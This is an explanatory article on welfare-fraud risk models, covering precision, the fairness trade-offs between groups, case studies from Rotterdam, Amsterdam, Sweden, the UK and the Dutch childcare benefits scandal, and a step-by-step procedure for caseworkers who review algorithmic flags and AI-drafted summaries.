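With a base rate *b*, a catch rate *c* and a false positive rate *f* (the share of correct claims that the model flags), the general formula is:

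precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Here that is 0.014 divided by 0.112. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even a small *f* produces many false positives.

A supplier could truthfully describe this model in flattering ways, even though it would lead to 9,800 people facing a check they did not deserve. The model classifies 89.6% of claims correctly, although a program that flagged nobody would classify 98% correctly. It is also much better than chance, since 11,200 random checks would find only 224 wrong claims.

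The test data can make a model look even better. In both Rotterdam's and Amsterdam's training data, about half the cases or more had the bad label. If half of the 100,000 claims were wrong, this same model would catch 35,000 of them and flag 5,000 correct ones, a precision of 87.5%. An agency that bought the model because of that figure would find its precision much lower on real claims, where a smaller share are wrong.

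The table shows how the numbers change with the threshold. Its catch rates and false positive rates are invented, but they follow a pattern typical of such scores.

| Threshold | Wrong claims caught | Correct claims flagged | Total flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,700 (85%) | 19,600 (20%) | 21,300 | 8.0% |
| Middle | 1,400 (70%) | 9,800 (10%) | 11,200 | 12.5% |
| High | 900 (45%) | 2,940 (3%) | 3,840 | 23.4% |
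| Very high | 400 (20%) | 490 (0.5%) | 890 | 44.9% |

At the middle threshold, staff check eight claims for each wrong one they find. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one adds 10,100 checks and finds 300 more wrong claims, or about 34 checks for each. An agency that looks only at the average will miss how few of the extra flags are correct. It should also consider whether it has enough staff. At two hours a check, the middle threshold requires 22,400 hours a year, or about 15 people. If the agency has only eight, claimants will wait or staff will rush the checks.

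### Why a model cannot be fair in every way

Suppose the 100,000 claims are divided equally between two groups, A and B, and that 1% of claims are wrong in group A and 3% in group B. The agency wants to treat the groups alike, which could mean several things. It could flag the same share of claims in each group. It could give honest people in both groups the same risk of being flagged, which means equal false positive rates. Or it could make flags equally likely to be right in both groups, which means equal precision.

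In every row of the table, the model raises 11,200 flags and catches 70% of the wrong claims in each group.

| What the agency makes equal | Share flagged, A and B | False positive rate, A and B | Precision, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag rate | 11.2% and 11.2% | 10.6% and 9.4% | 6.3% and 18.8% |
| False positive rate | 10.6% and 11.8% | 10% and 10% | 6.6% and 17.8% |
| Precision | 5.6% and 16.8% | 4.9% and 15.2% | 12.5% and 12.5% |

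Under equal precision, an honest person in group B is three times as likely to be checked as an honest person in group A, even though this standard sounds the most neutral.

Even a better model could not have the same flag rate, precision and false positive rate for both groups unless the groups had the same base rate or the model never flagged a correct claim. If the flag rates and precision are equal, each group has the same number of false positives per 1,000 claims. But group B has fewer correct claims per 1,000, so those false positives are a larger share of its correct claims, and its false positive rate is higher.

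Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained figures that show the conflict between fairness measures in Amsterdam's original model. The model flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones. Among applicants who did not merit investigation, it flagged 44% of the non-Dutch and 26% of the Dutch. But flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often, 40% of the time compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants. The model can therefore look biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first two measures and against Dutch applicants on the third.

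The same figures imply that staff considered about 60% of the non-Dutch cases and 47% of the Dutch cases worth investigating. The data don't show how much of that gap was real and how much came from earlier suspicion, and requiring equal precision builds the whole gap into the result. For a benefits agency, the false positive rate seems the better starting point, since accurate flags on other people don't help an honest claimant who is waiting for food money. But a caseworker also needs a score to mean the same thing for everyone, so a large difference in precision still needs explaining.

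### Rotterdam

Rotterdam, the second-largest Dutch city, used its model from 2017 to 2021. The consultancy Accenture helped build it. Each year the city used the model's scores to select about 1,000 of its roughly 30,000 benefit recipients for investigation. Some only had to send in documents. Investigators visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes to see how many people lived there.

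Braun and colleagues asked dozens of public bodies for the inner workings of fraud models, and only Rotterdam gave them the model itself. It also accidentally released the training data inside the code of some charts. This let them run the model as often as they liked.

The fraud model was tested in two ways. The first test compared the scores of groups as they appeared in the data, such as parents and people without children. The second compared scores across copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic. For example, every person was a man in one copy and a woman in the other, so any difference in scores was caused by gender.

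The results for parents show why the researchers needed both the real data and the altered data. In the real data, parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data. When the researchers changed every record to show one child and left everything else the same, the factor fell to 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics associated with parenthood, such as a past relationship. By contrast, the gap in average scores between women and men nearly doubled, to almost 0.02, when only gender differed, because something else in the data had been raising men's scores. In that test, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to pass the threshold.

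Language had a larger effect. A person with poor Dutch was 2.2 times as likely as the same person with good Dutch to be flagged. About 20 of the features concerned language, and one recorded which of 265 languages a person spoke. Many people had the code 0, and they were over-represented in the high-risk group, though the city admitted it did not know what the code meant.

The researchers also invented whole profiles based on interviews with people who had been investigated. One was a mother of two with money problems whose two-year relationship had ended. She was almost three times as likely to be flagged as a man with the opposite characteristics. Another was a young Arabic-speaking man who shared a home in a largely migrant district. A migrant mother who combined the two profiles was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

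These tests show what raised the score, but not whether the model was wrong about the groups, because the city withheld the investigation results needed to tell whether high scorers had broken the rules more often. Some of the altered profiles were also odd, such as people over 60 with a young child. The researchers repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results.

The evidence on accuracy is less open to dispute because it comes from the city's own evaluation, in which the model was 50% better than choosing people at random. If random checks found problems in 21 out of 100 cases, checks on people the model chose would have found them in about 32 out of 100. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's performance curve, called it "essentially random guessing". That is a little harsh, but the gain was small for a system that needed 315 facts about each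 person.

Rotterdam accepted the findings as valid and said it had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the features four times before it stopped using the model in 2021, and it came to regard the language features as an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. External auditors had also found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to the Pulitzer Center. The code contained a check for over-represented groups, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, by van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, argues that examining the categories alone could have revealed the biases before launch. That is surely right for language, but finding the smaller effect of gender, which other features partly hid, would have taken a test like the one Braun and colleagues ran.

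### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to do better after Rotterdam's troubles and a national scandal over childcare benefits. Ordinarily, a caseworker reads each application and passes doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of those investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted a model that would refer fewer people for investigation and be right more often. It expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

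Amsterdam took many precautions with Smart Check. The model did not use gender, nationality, age or postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. It used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that is easier to understand than most. The city consulted its data protection officer and the firm Deloitte, and assessed the effects on privacy and human rights. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, on the public register of Dutch government algorithms, describes three stages of human work after the model flagged a case. One official checked whether the case needed investigation, another investigated, and a third made the final decision. Staff also had training and written instructions on automation bias.

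The city's Participation Council, a 15-member group that included benefit recipients and advocates, got the city to remove age from the model's features and use fewer features overall. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, which it considered disproportionate when so few applications were fraudulent.

The city measured fairness by what Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, which is the proportion of everyone in a group who are wrongly flagged. It chose this measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had staff recheck the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Although nationality was not one of the model's features, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens, and people with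 a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western nationality. Men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women.

The city also tested its own caseworkers, which agencies rarely do. They made the opposite mistakes from the model, wrongly flagging women more often than men and Dutch people more often than others.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted the training data, making some old cases count more than others. Among the cases that had merited investigation, they gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones, and they did the reverse among the cases that had not. This weakened the link between suspicion and features common among migrants. The shares of wrong flags in the two groups became almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

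Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting for one group could leave others, such as migrant women, worse off and that nobody would notice. Lighthouse Reports later found a similar problem among parents, whom the city had not looked at. Full-time parents had already been more likely than people without children to be wrongly flagged, and the gap was wider after the reweighting.

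In mid-2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model, and this time its flags had consequences. The model was meant to flag fewer people than caseworkers had, but it flagged more, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

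Lighthouse Reports convincingly explains the excess of flags. More than half of the training cases were "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flag about 7% of claimants, so a threshold suited to the training data was too low for real applications. The city could have raised the threshold. The reversed bias is harder to explain, though chance may have played some part, because there were few wrong flags in each group among the 1,600 applications.

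It is also unclear how directly the pilot compared the model with ordinary casework. According to the Pulitzer Center, a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model completely replaced the old process during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the biases of the two. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the finding that Smart Check was no better than caseworkers relies on figures from an earlier period, with different applicants.

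In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a model with so much bias. The work had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, would have liked about 12 more months to improve the model. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that the city had gone back to a process it knew was biased. This is a strong objection. A model's biases are at least easier to measure and adjust than those of a few dozen caseworkers, and Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in its welfare work.

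The critics reply that a better model would still be the wrong project. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council said claimants had always known the existing process was discriminatory, and she wanted the city to deal with living costs and paperwork. Elisabeth IJmker, a councillor, thought the money could have paid for people to contact claimants personally. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find residents who are entitled to help but never apply. That algorithm would still make errors, but a person it wrongly identified would have to do little more than read a letter. Harry Bodaar, a city welfare policy adviser who had worked on Smart Check, said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate applications again.

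### France and Sweden

CNAF, the French family benefits agency, also uses a risk-scoring model, and it confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had never audited the model for bias. By June 2025 campaigners were taking it to court, arguing that the algorithm discriminates against people on low incomes and people with disabilities. It is less clear what CNAF has done since then. The lack of an audit harms claimants and also weakens CNAF's defence, because an agency cannot disprove the accusation without measuring its false positives by group.

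In November 2024, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet published an investigation of a model used by Försäkringskassan, Sweden's social insurance agency. In June 2025, the data protection authority, IMY, began an inquiry into the selection of parents for checks on a benefit for those who stay at home with a sick child. After this outside pressure, the agency discontinued the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. IMY has since closed the case with its decision, *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*.

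Sweden still uses data to select people. In a 2026 report to the government, Försäkringskassan describes data-driven methods for forecasts and various kinds of checks. A proposed law would give it wider powers to analyse personal data and select cases. Sweden's human rights institute, Institutet för mänskliga rättigheter (2026), supported better handling of data but warned in February against expanding such analysis at the same time. The order matters because, if the agency's records are still full of errors when it trains the next model, the model will learn from those errors.

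### The British models

DWP publishes more than most agencies about its model for Universal Credit advances, but it had to be pressed to do so. A February 2024 internal analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, and the public learned of it through a freedom of information request by the Public Law Project, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*.

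In an assessment published in July 2025, DWP compares how often the model refers people in each group to an employee with how often the employee then refuses the advance. DWP treats a refusal as proof that the referral was correct, so a mistaken refusal counts in the model's favour.

| Group and comparison | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, against 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
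| Aged 55–65, against 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals, against UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples, against single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness, against did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model performs badly for people aged 55 to 65. It refers them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and those referrals are correct much less often. DWP acknowledged that the model works less well than expected for some ages and promised to retrain it, but concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination.

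DWP regards a result as good if a group's referral rate and the share of its referrals that are correct are both higher or both lower than the comparison group's. The result for couples passes this test because both figures are lower than for single people. But a referral of a couple is only a quarter as likely to be correct as a referral of a single person, so the result would clearly fail a test of equal precision, which requires referrals to be equally likely to be correct for both groups.

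Whether the model appears biased by nationality depends on the measure used. Its precision is nearly equal for UK and non-UK nationals. But because it refers non-UK nationals much more often, those who request an advance are more than twice as likely as UK nationals who do so to be referred by mistake, which Amsterdam's measure would have counted as bias. DWP's assurance to the IMA that nationality is not a factor in the model does not settle whether it is biased, since nationality was not a factor in Smart Check either.

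Age was the only legally protected characteristic that DWP could test, because too few of the referred claimants had answered its optional questions on matters such as ethnicity. The analysis therefore leaves out the groups that critics worry about most.

DWP also calculates that the model is 2.9 times as effective as a control sample of requests, half of which the model had rated high risk and half low risk. If the two halves counted equally, the ratio could not exceed 2, because the high-risk half alone would give the sample at least half of the model's success rate. DWP must have weighted the halves, probably to match their real proportions, but it does not explain how. In July 2026 its most senior official sent the Public Accounts Committee a new assessment of the model's effectiveness.

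A fraud model can perform worse after rollout than in its pilot, as happened with the housing benefit scores that DWP passes to local councils. In the pilot, two in three reviewed claims were wrong, and DWP used this to justify a national rollout, according to Big Brother Watch's *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Over the next three years, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, affecting more than 200,000 people, according to official figures reported in the Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024).

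A likely reason is that a pilot can be limited to the highest scores, while a national programme with targets has to go further down the list, where precision is lower. One correct flag in three may still be much better than random checks would achieve, but nobody can tell without a random comparison. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, puts the cost of the needless reviews at £4.4 million, or about £22 each, not counting the claimants' time and worry.

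DWP is testing its newest model, which is meant to choose Universal Credit claims for review. When International Business Times UK reported the test on 19 November 2026, researchers were warning that it could put some claimants at a disadvantage. These reviews look for a wider range of problems than the advances model does. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a case at risk of being incorrect may involve overpayment, underpayment or fraud. DWP will need separate labels for each, or the model may learn to find whichever is most common. The one-in-five error rate of DWP's 2024-25 reviews is already a useful baseline, and using a model that does no better would not be justified.

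### What an agency must show before launch

The agency needs a random sample of recent claims, which staff investigate fully without seeing the model's scores. Old investigations cannot replace this sample, for the reasons illustrated by Rotterdam's training data. The sample has to be large. With a base rate of 2%, 5,000 claims contain about 100 wrong ones. If the model catches 70 of those, its true catch rate is probably between 60% and 80%. A group that makes up a tenth of claimants would have only about ten wrong claims in the sample, and if the model caught seven of them, its true catch rate for that group could be anything from 40% to 90%. For small groups, the agency should investigate extra claims or admit that it does not know how well the model works.

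The agency should then compare the model with random selection and with caseworkers alone, on the same claims and with the same number of checks. If each method picks 3,840 of the 100,000 claims in the example, random selection will find about 77 wrong ones and the model, at its high threshold, about 900. The agency has to run the test to learn how many wrong claims caseworkers would find. Caseworkers should choose claims without seeing the scores, and the investigators should not know which method picked a claim. If caseworkers find 850, the model adds very little accuracy. It might still save them reading time, but then the agency should defend it as a way to save time, not as a better detector of fraud. Since a caseworker will review the model's flags in practice, the agency should also test the two together.

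The agency should set the threshold using the realistic base rate from the sample and the number of checks its staff can do properly. It should also state how many people will be checked needlessly each year and how long their payments will be delayed, because a minister who approves "a precision of 12.5%" may not realise that this means needless checks on 9,800 people.

Elected politicians should choose the fairness measure after hearing from claimants and before seeing the results. Otherwise the agency can pick whichever measure its model passes. Amsterdam's councillors learned of Smart Check after years of work on it, in the month the pilot was due to begin, and IJmker felt that the city was informing the council instead of asking it. The agency should also report the other measures for every group it can identify, including groups that nobody has complained about, as the case of Amsterdam's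 parents shows.

A good test cannot guarantee a fair system. Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, argues that you can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. The agency should therefore start with a small live trial, keep part of the ordinary process running for comparison, and write down in advance what result would end the trial. Monitoring after launch can catch later changes, but stopping is easier while the old process exists. Amsterdam had decided beforehand that Smart Check must be unbiased and better than its caseworkers. When the model failed on both counts, the city still had caseworkers who could take the applications back.

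## What a caseworker must know and do before deciding

Even a well-tested fraud model flags mostly correct claims, and caseworkers can't tell from the score which ones are correct, so they have to check each claim. The procedure below applies to both flags and recommended refusals. Most of it is ordinary good casework, but the order of the steps matters more when a system has produced an answer before anyone has opened the file.

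### From first view to written reasons

1. Form a first view from the file. The caseworker reads the application and the evidence before she looks at the system's output, then writes one line on what she would decide and what still puzzles her. If she sees a high score first, she is likely to read the file looking for whatever explains it.
2. Read the output and be exact about what it means. A high score may mean only that this application resembles earlier ones that contained mistakes. A caseworker who skips this step will supply her own meaning, and "high risk" easily turns into "probably lying".
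3. Check the data behind it. She confirms that the record belongs to this person, covers the right months and measures what the law measures, such as pay before tax. Without this check she may approve a correct calculation based on the wrong figures, as a reviewer of Robodebt's averaged incomes would have done.
4. Look for facts the system cannot hold. A landlord's letter, a note of an old phone call or a spell in hospital may explain the whole discrepancy, but the database has no field for it. If she skips this step, she considers only the possibilities that the designers thought of.
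5. Hear the claimant. She states the exact doubt, names the document that would settle it and allows enough time to find it. "Please prove that you are entitled" gives an honest person nothing to answer. An agency that asks in a place where nobody looks ends up treating silence as guilt, as Michigan's did.
6. Decide. She applies the rule to the facts she has established and compares the result with her first view and with the recommendation. Where they differ, she should be able to name the fact that made the difference. Otherwise she may simply have picked the result that is easiest to explain to a supervisor.
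7. Record reasons that stand without the score. They give the facts, the evidence and the rule. She can check them by deleting every mention of the system and seeing whether the decision still makes sense. If it doesn't, the claimant has nothing to dispute, and the agency will struggle to prove that a person decided.

The caseworker needs to complete all seven steps before she refuses, reduces or stops a benefit. She can clear some claims sooner. For example, if she finds that the income record belongs to another man with the same name, she can clear the claim at the third step without phoning anyone.

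The first step has some experimental support. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos gave 199 people advice from a simulated AI on changing the ingredients of a meal. Some designs made people think for themselves, for example by having them choose before they saw the advice. People followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw the advice with an explanation. They also liked these designs less, so an agency shouldn't judge this step by a staff satisfaction survey.

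### What she needs to know about the system

A caseworker can learn what she needs to know about a model from a one-page note, if somebody keeps the note up to date. The figures here come from the invented model with 100,000 claims, and the other entries are invented too.

| What she needs to know | What the note might say |
|---|---|
| What the output measures | The score estimates the chance of a serious error in the claim. It does not measure dishonesty. |
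| How often it is wrong | Of every eight flagged claims, about one is seriously wrong. The model also misses three in ten of the wrong claims. |
| For whom it is less reliable | Flags on people with several employers are wrong more often than other flags. |
| Which data it used | Monthly pay totals from employers, up to six weeks old, with no breakdown. |

Because of the warning about groups, the caseworker should check more closely how the system added up three part-time wages, but she can't tell from the warning whether this cleaner left one out.

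A caseworker doesn't need to understand the model's mathematics. Knowing how 500 decision trees combine into one number would not help her judge whether a tenancy agreement is genuine. Someone else at the agency does need to understand it, to test the model and stop it if necessary. If the system uses fixed rules instead, the caseworker should be able to redo the calculation herself.

A caseworker also has to know the benefit rules well, which is harder to keep up when software does most of the routine work. AUTO-WELF found that caseworkers are rarely involved directly in designing these systems, which wastes their knowledge. For example, a caseworker may have known for years that one large employer files its payroll late, and the people writing the note should ask her.

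### The Dutch officials who did not know why they had the file

Officials in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal had almost none of this information. The Dutch government reimburses part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for those on low incomes, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The government pays in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so a family can end up owing money.

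In April 2013 Toeslagen, the tax authority's benefits office, began using a risk model for childcare and rent benefits. Developers trained it on earlier applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Every month, before payments went out, the model gave each new or changed application a score between 0 and 1. It used several dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. The average score was 0.05. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for.

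The Dutch finance ministry told parliament that the officials who reviewed these files knew neither the risk score nor why the model had selected the file (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021). They compared the application with the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong. Parents who asked what was missing often got no answer, and Amnesty writes that the authorities consistently refused to clarify their decisions. Officials could hardly have explained a selection they didn't understand themselves, but that doesn't excuse refusing to say which document was missing.

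Hiding the score may have been reasonable. DWP also hides it from the people who review advances, which keeps it from influencing their first view. But the Dutch officials never learned why a file had been selected, even after they had formed a view. If the model had selected a file because the nursery was 40 kilometres from home, one phone call might have settled the matter. Without knowing the reason, the official had to search the whole file for anything wrong.

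Officials usually had a good chance of finding something wrong, and until the end of 2019 Toeslagen applied the law very strictly. According to Ministerie van Financiën (2022), an official could stop the benefit and reclaim it because information was missing or because the parent had not paid a small part of their contribution. A parent who had received €12,000 and was €200 short on the contribution could owe the full €12,000. Toeslagen also lost or misfiled some of the evidence parents sent, and then wrongly corrected their benefits because it was missing.

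The ministry correctly stressed that staff, not the model, always decided who was entitled to benefits. This didn't protect the parents, because officials had a rule that barely distinguished a mistake from fraud, and they had no specific question to ask the family.

#### Nationality in the score

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Applicants with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. The ministry said it included the indicator because a criminal group had recently used people brought from Bulgaria to collect benefits on a large scale, and because staff had the impression that applicants without Dutch nationality made more mistakes.

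Nationality has some legal relevance to entitlement because it can affect whether a person is living in the country lawfully. But the model had no indicator for lawful residence, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens. The authority found the use of nationality in the model unlawful and discriminatory. Ministerie van Financiën (2021) told parliament that it accepted the authority's conclusions, and the authority later fined the minister.

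By then Toeslagen had removed the indicator from the childcare model, in October 2018, and from the rent model, after April 2019, because it no longer helped to predict mistakes. Another indicator, the age of a person's citizen service number, was meant to show how long someone had been in the country. The ministry later admitted that this indicator could also be linked to nationality.

If officials had seen "not Dutch" on the screen as a reason for selection, one of them might have objected years earlier. This is far from certain, because the indicator was included partly because of their own colleagues' impressions.

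#### The harm and the findings

Officials reviewed about 79,000 people whom the model had selected across both benefits between 2014 and 2019. Single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among them. New claimants waited at least a month, and sometimes several, for their first payment. The ministry says existing claimants kept their old payment and waited only for the increase, but Amnesty says selection led immediately to suspension.

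The debts did much more damage. Families had to repay tens of thousands of euros at once, and some lost their homes, their marriages or custody of their children. Amnesty reports that if parents already labelled as fraudsters owed more than €3,000, the tax authority also recorded deliberate intent or gross negligence, without checking for either. These parents could then no longer repay in instalments.

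Amnesty calls the model a small but important aspect of the scandal, in which investigators also pursued whole childcare organisations they suspected of fraud. Some of these investigators received the score too. A screening team that assessed reports of abuse had it and could pass it on to the fraud teams, although the ministry had earlier told parliament that those investigations did not use the model. Some officials could therefore have a score without knowing what it was based on, while others had only the file.

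Nobody has a firm count of the benefits scandal's victims. Bouwmeester (2023), in *System failure in the digital welfare state*, estimates that 26,000 people were wrongly treated as deliberate frauds. The number of people compensated is a poor measure, because at least 20,000 of them were not really victims, according to sources of the newspaper NRC quoted in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026).

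The cabinet fell over the scandal in January 2021. A parliamentary inquiry, summarised in the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), found that government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people, and that flawed laws had erased the distinction between fraud and mistakes. It also found that agencies had worsened the harm by sharing "unsubstantiated risk scores". It recommended a right to personal contact with the government, which would let claimants demand the fifth step of the procedure.

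Compensation is unfinished. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that a foundation handling claims for extra compensation was completing about 300 a month in September, but needs to complete at least 675 a month to make every entitled parent an offer by the end of 2027. A court in The Hague has also held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti's *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026) raised the judgment, published on 25 November 2026, with the government in parliament.

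### What explanations can do

The right kind of reason for each selection would have helped the Dutch officials. The table uses invented explanations for a childcare application.

| Explanation | Example | What the caseworker can check | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of influential factors | Long distance to nursery, low contribution | Whether the facts are true | Whether they matter in law |
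| Comparison with similar cases | Five similar applications, four of them correct | How this family differs | Mistakes in the old decisions |
| Cited rule | Parents must pay their own share, and this one paid €180 of €230 | The rule and both amounts | An exception elsewhere in the law |

A list of factors shows her which inputs affected the model's score. It can direct her to the nursery's address, but using a distant nursery isn't an offence, and a caseworker in a hurry may treat the factors as findings. A cited rule is the easiest explanation to check and the most useful in a written decision, but it is available only when the system actually applied a rule. A learned model follows no legal rule when it produces a score, so software that cites one has found it afterwards.

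Experiments suggest that explaining a system's answer can make people less likely to catch its mistakes. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in. This is another reason not to fill a caseworker's screen with a model's weights.

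The type of explanation seems to matter. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making with Explanations* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) found that lists of factors increased over-reliance, while examples of similar cases led to better decisions than the lists did. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023), people solved mazes with AI help. On difficult mazes, they were less likely to follow wrong advice when the explanation made the answer easy to check.

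None of these experiments involved benefit claims or people trained to decide them, so the results may not fully apply to casework. Still, the maze result fits casework well. If the explanation is only "income too high", the caseworker has to search for the figure, whereas a link to line 4 of the September payslip lets her check it in ten seconds. An agency should ask for explanations that caseworkers can check against evidence outside the model.

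### Language models that summarise, draft and answer

Language models could help caseworkers with the reading. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) tested one on the notes of a large Canadian child welfare agency. Child welfare is not a benefit, but its caseworkers also have long files to read. In the agency's longest cases, a family had on average about 124 notes of some 240 words each, or roughly 30,000 words, which take about two hours to read.

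Each family has a service plan that lists activities, such as counselling that a parent should attend. The researchers used Llama 3.1, a small model that can run on the agency's own computers, to classify whether each of 6,031 notes from 100 cases showed progress on an activity. The model first summarised each note and then classified the summary. One researcher labelled all the notes by hand and asked colleagues from the agency about the doubtful ones.

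| Length of case | Agreement with the human labels | Relevant notes missed | Irrelevant notes marked relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 145 days | 80% | 14% | 27% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 14% | 32% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 15% | 47% |
| 388 days or more | 73% | 13% | 38% |

Llama 3.1 did worse on the longer cases, where caseworkers would most want help. Some mistakes had simple causes. For example, it missed a note about a mother's hospital stay because it didn't recognise the hospital's acronym or the term "Form 1", which here signalled mental health care. A current model would probably do better on that, since Llama 3.1 dates from 2024.

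Other mistakes may be harder to remove. Agency staff could not readily agree whether a caseworker who reluctantly mediated between two parents had made progress on a plan to find them a mediator. In the longest cases, new troubles such as an arrest had often made the plan out of date, so a summary built around it could be accurate and still omit what mattered most. The researchers conclude that such models may help caseworkers navigate a file but should not make the judgement. They did not test caseworkers using the tool, so the study can't show whether people would have caught its mistakes.

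A caseworker can more easily catch a note the model wrongly marks as relevant than a relevant note it misses. She opens the marked note and sees that it is about a bus pass, for example, but she has no reason to open the one the model missed. In a file with 60 relevant notes, a model with a 13% miss rate would miss about eight.

A caseworker can notice a wrong score more easily than an omission from a summary, because she has the file beside the score and can check one against the other. A summary replaces the file, so she has nothing to compare it with. The tool should therefore list every document with its date and a link, including those it did not use. She should read the newest documents in full, along with everything the claimant has sent since the last decision. Before refusing a claim, she should also read whatever the decision depends on, whether or not it appears in the summary.

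Another risk of having a language model draft the reasons is that it can write an equally fluent refusal or grant for the same claim, so a well-written draft is no evidence that the decision is right. The caseworker should write down the outcome, the decisive fact and the rule before the model drafts anything. Otherwise, she may sign reasons that played no part in her decision. The model can put her notes into plain language, and she should check that it has added nothing.

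For policy questions, the tool's answer should quote the rule and give the date it applies from, and the caseworker should open the rule before using it. The wording of her question also matters. If she asks whether back pay counts as income, the tool may correctly answer yes when she needed to know which month it counts in.

### A back payment that looked like hidden income

In the invented city of Norhaven, the income limit for food vouchers is €1,600 a month. Households with income below €1,400 get a voucher worth €120 a month, and those between €1,400 and €1,600 get €90. Ana Kovač, a hospital cleaner who lives alone, has reported pay of €1,350 every month and receives €120. In October the software finds an employer's record of €2,610 for September and recommends stopping her voucher because of undeclared income above the limit.

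Marta, the caseworker, reads the file first. It contains eight payslips, from January to August, each for €1,350. She writes that the claimant is entitled on the evidence so far and that the September payslip is not due until the end of the month. She opens the recommendation only after writing this.

Marta checks the employer's record. It belongs to the right person and month, and the amount is before tax, as the rules require. The data are accurate, so this step does not clear the claim. But the record contains only a total. In the file, she finds a colleague's note of a phone call in May, when Kovač mentioned a dispute with the hospital about night pay that the software had no field to record.

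Marta phones Kovač, tells her about the €2,610 and asks for the September payslip. It arrives the next day and shows €1,350 in basic pay, €140 in night allowance and €1,120 in back pay, which is €140 for each of the previous eight months. Norhaven's rules count back pay in the months when the person earned it, so Kovač's income was €1,490 a month from January to September. That is under the limit but too high for the larger voucher.

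Sympathy alone would not have produced that answer, because schemes differ. Universal Credit generally counts wages in the period when they arrive, so the same payslip could lawfully reduce an award there. Marta had to look up the rule. She records these reasons:

> Ms Kovač keeps her food voucher. Her September pay of €2,610 includes €1,120 in night allowance that her employer owed her for January to August. Under article 12 of the voucher rules, back pay counts in the months in which the person earned it. Her income was therefore €1,490 a month, below the limit of €1,600. Because her income is above €1,400, the voucher will fall from €120 to €90 a month from November. The city will not reclaim anything for earlier months, because she reported all the pay she had received at the time (article 19). This decision is based on her payslips for January to September and a phone call with her on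 14 October.

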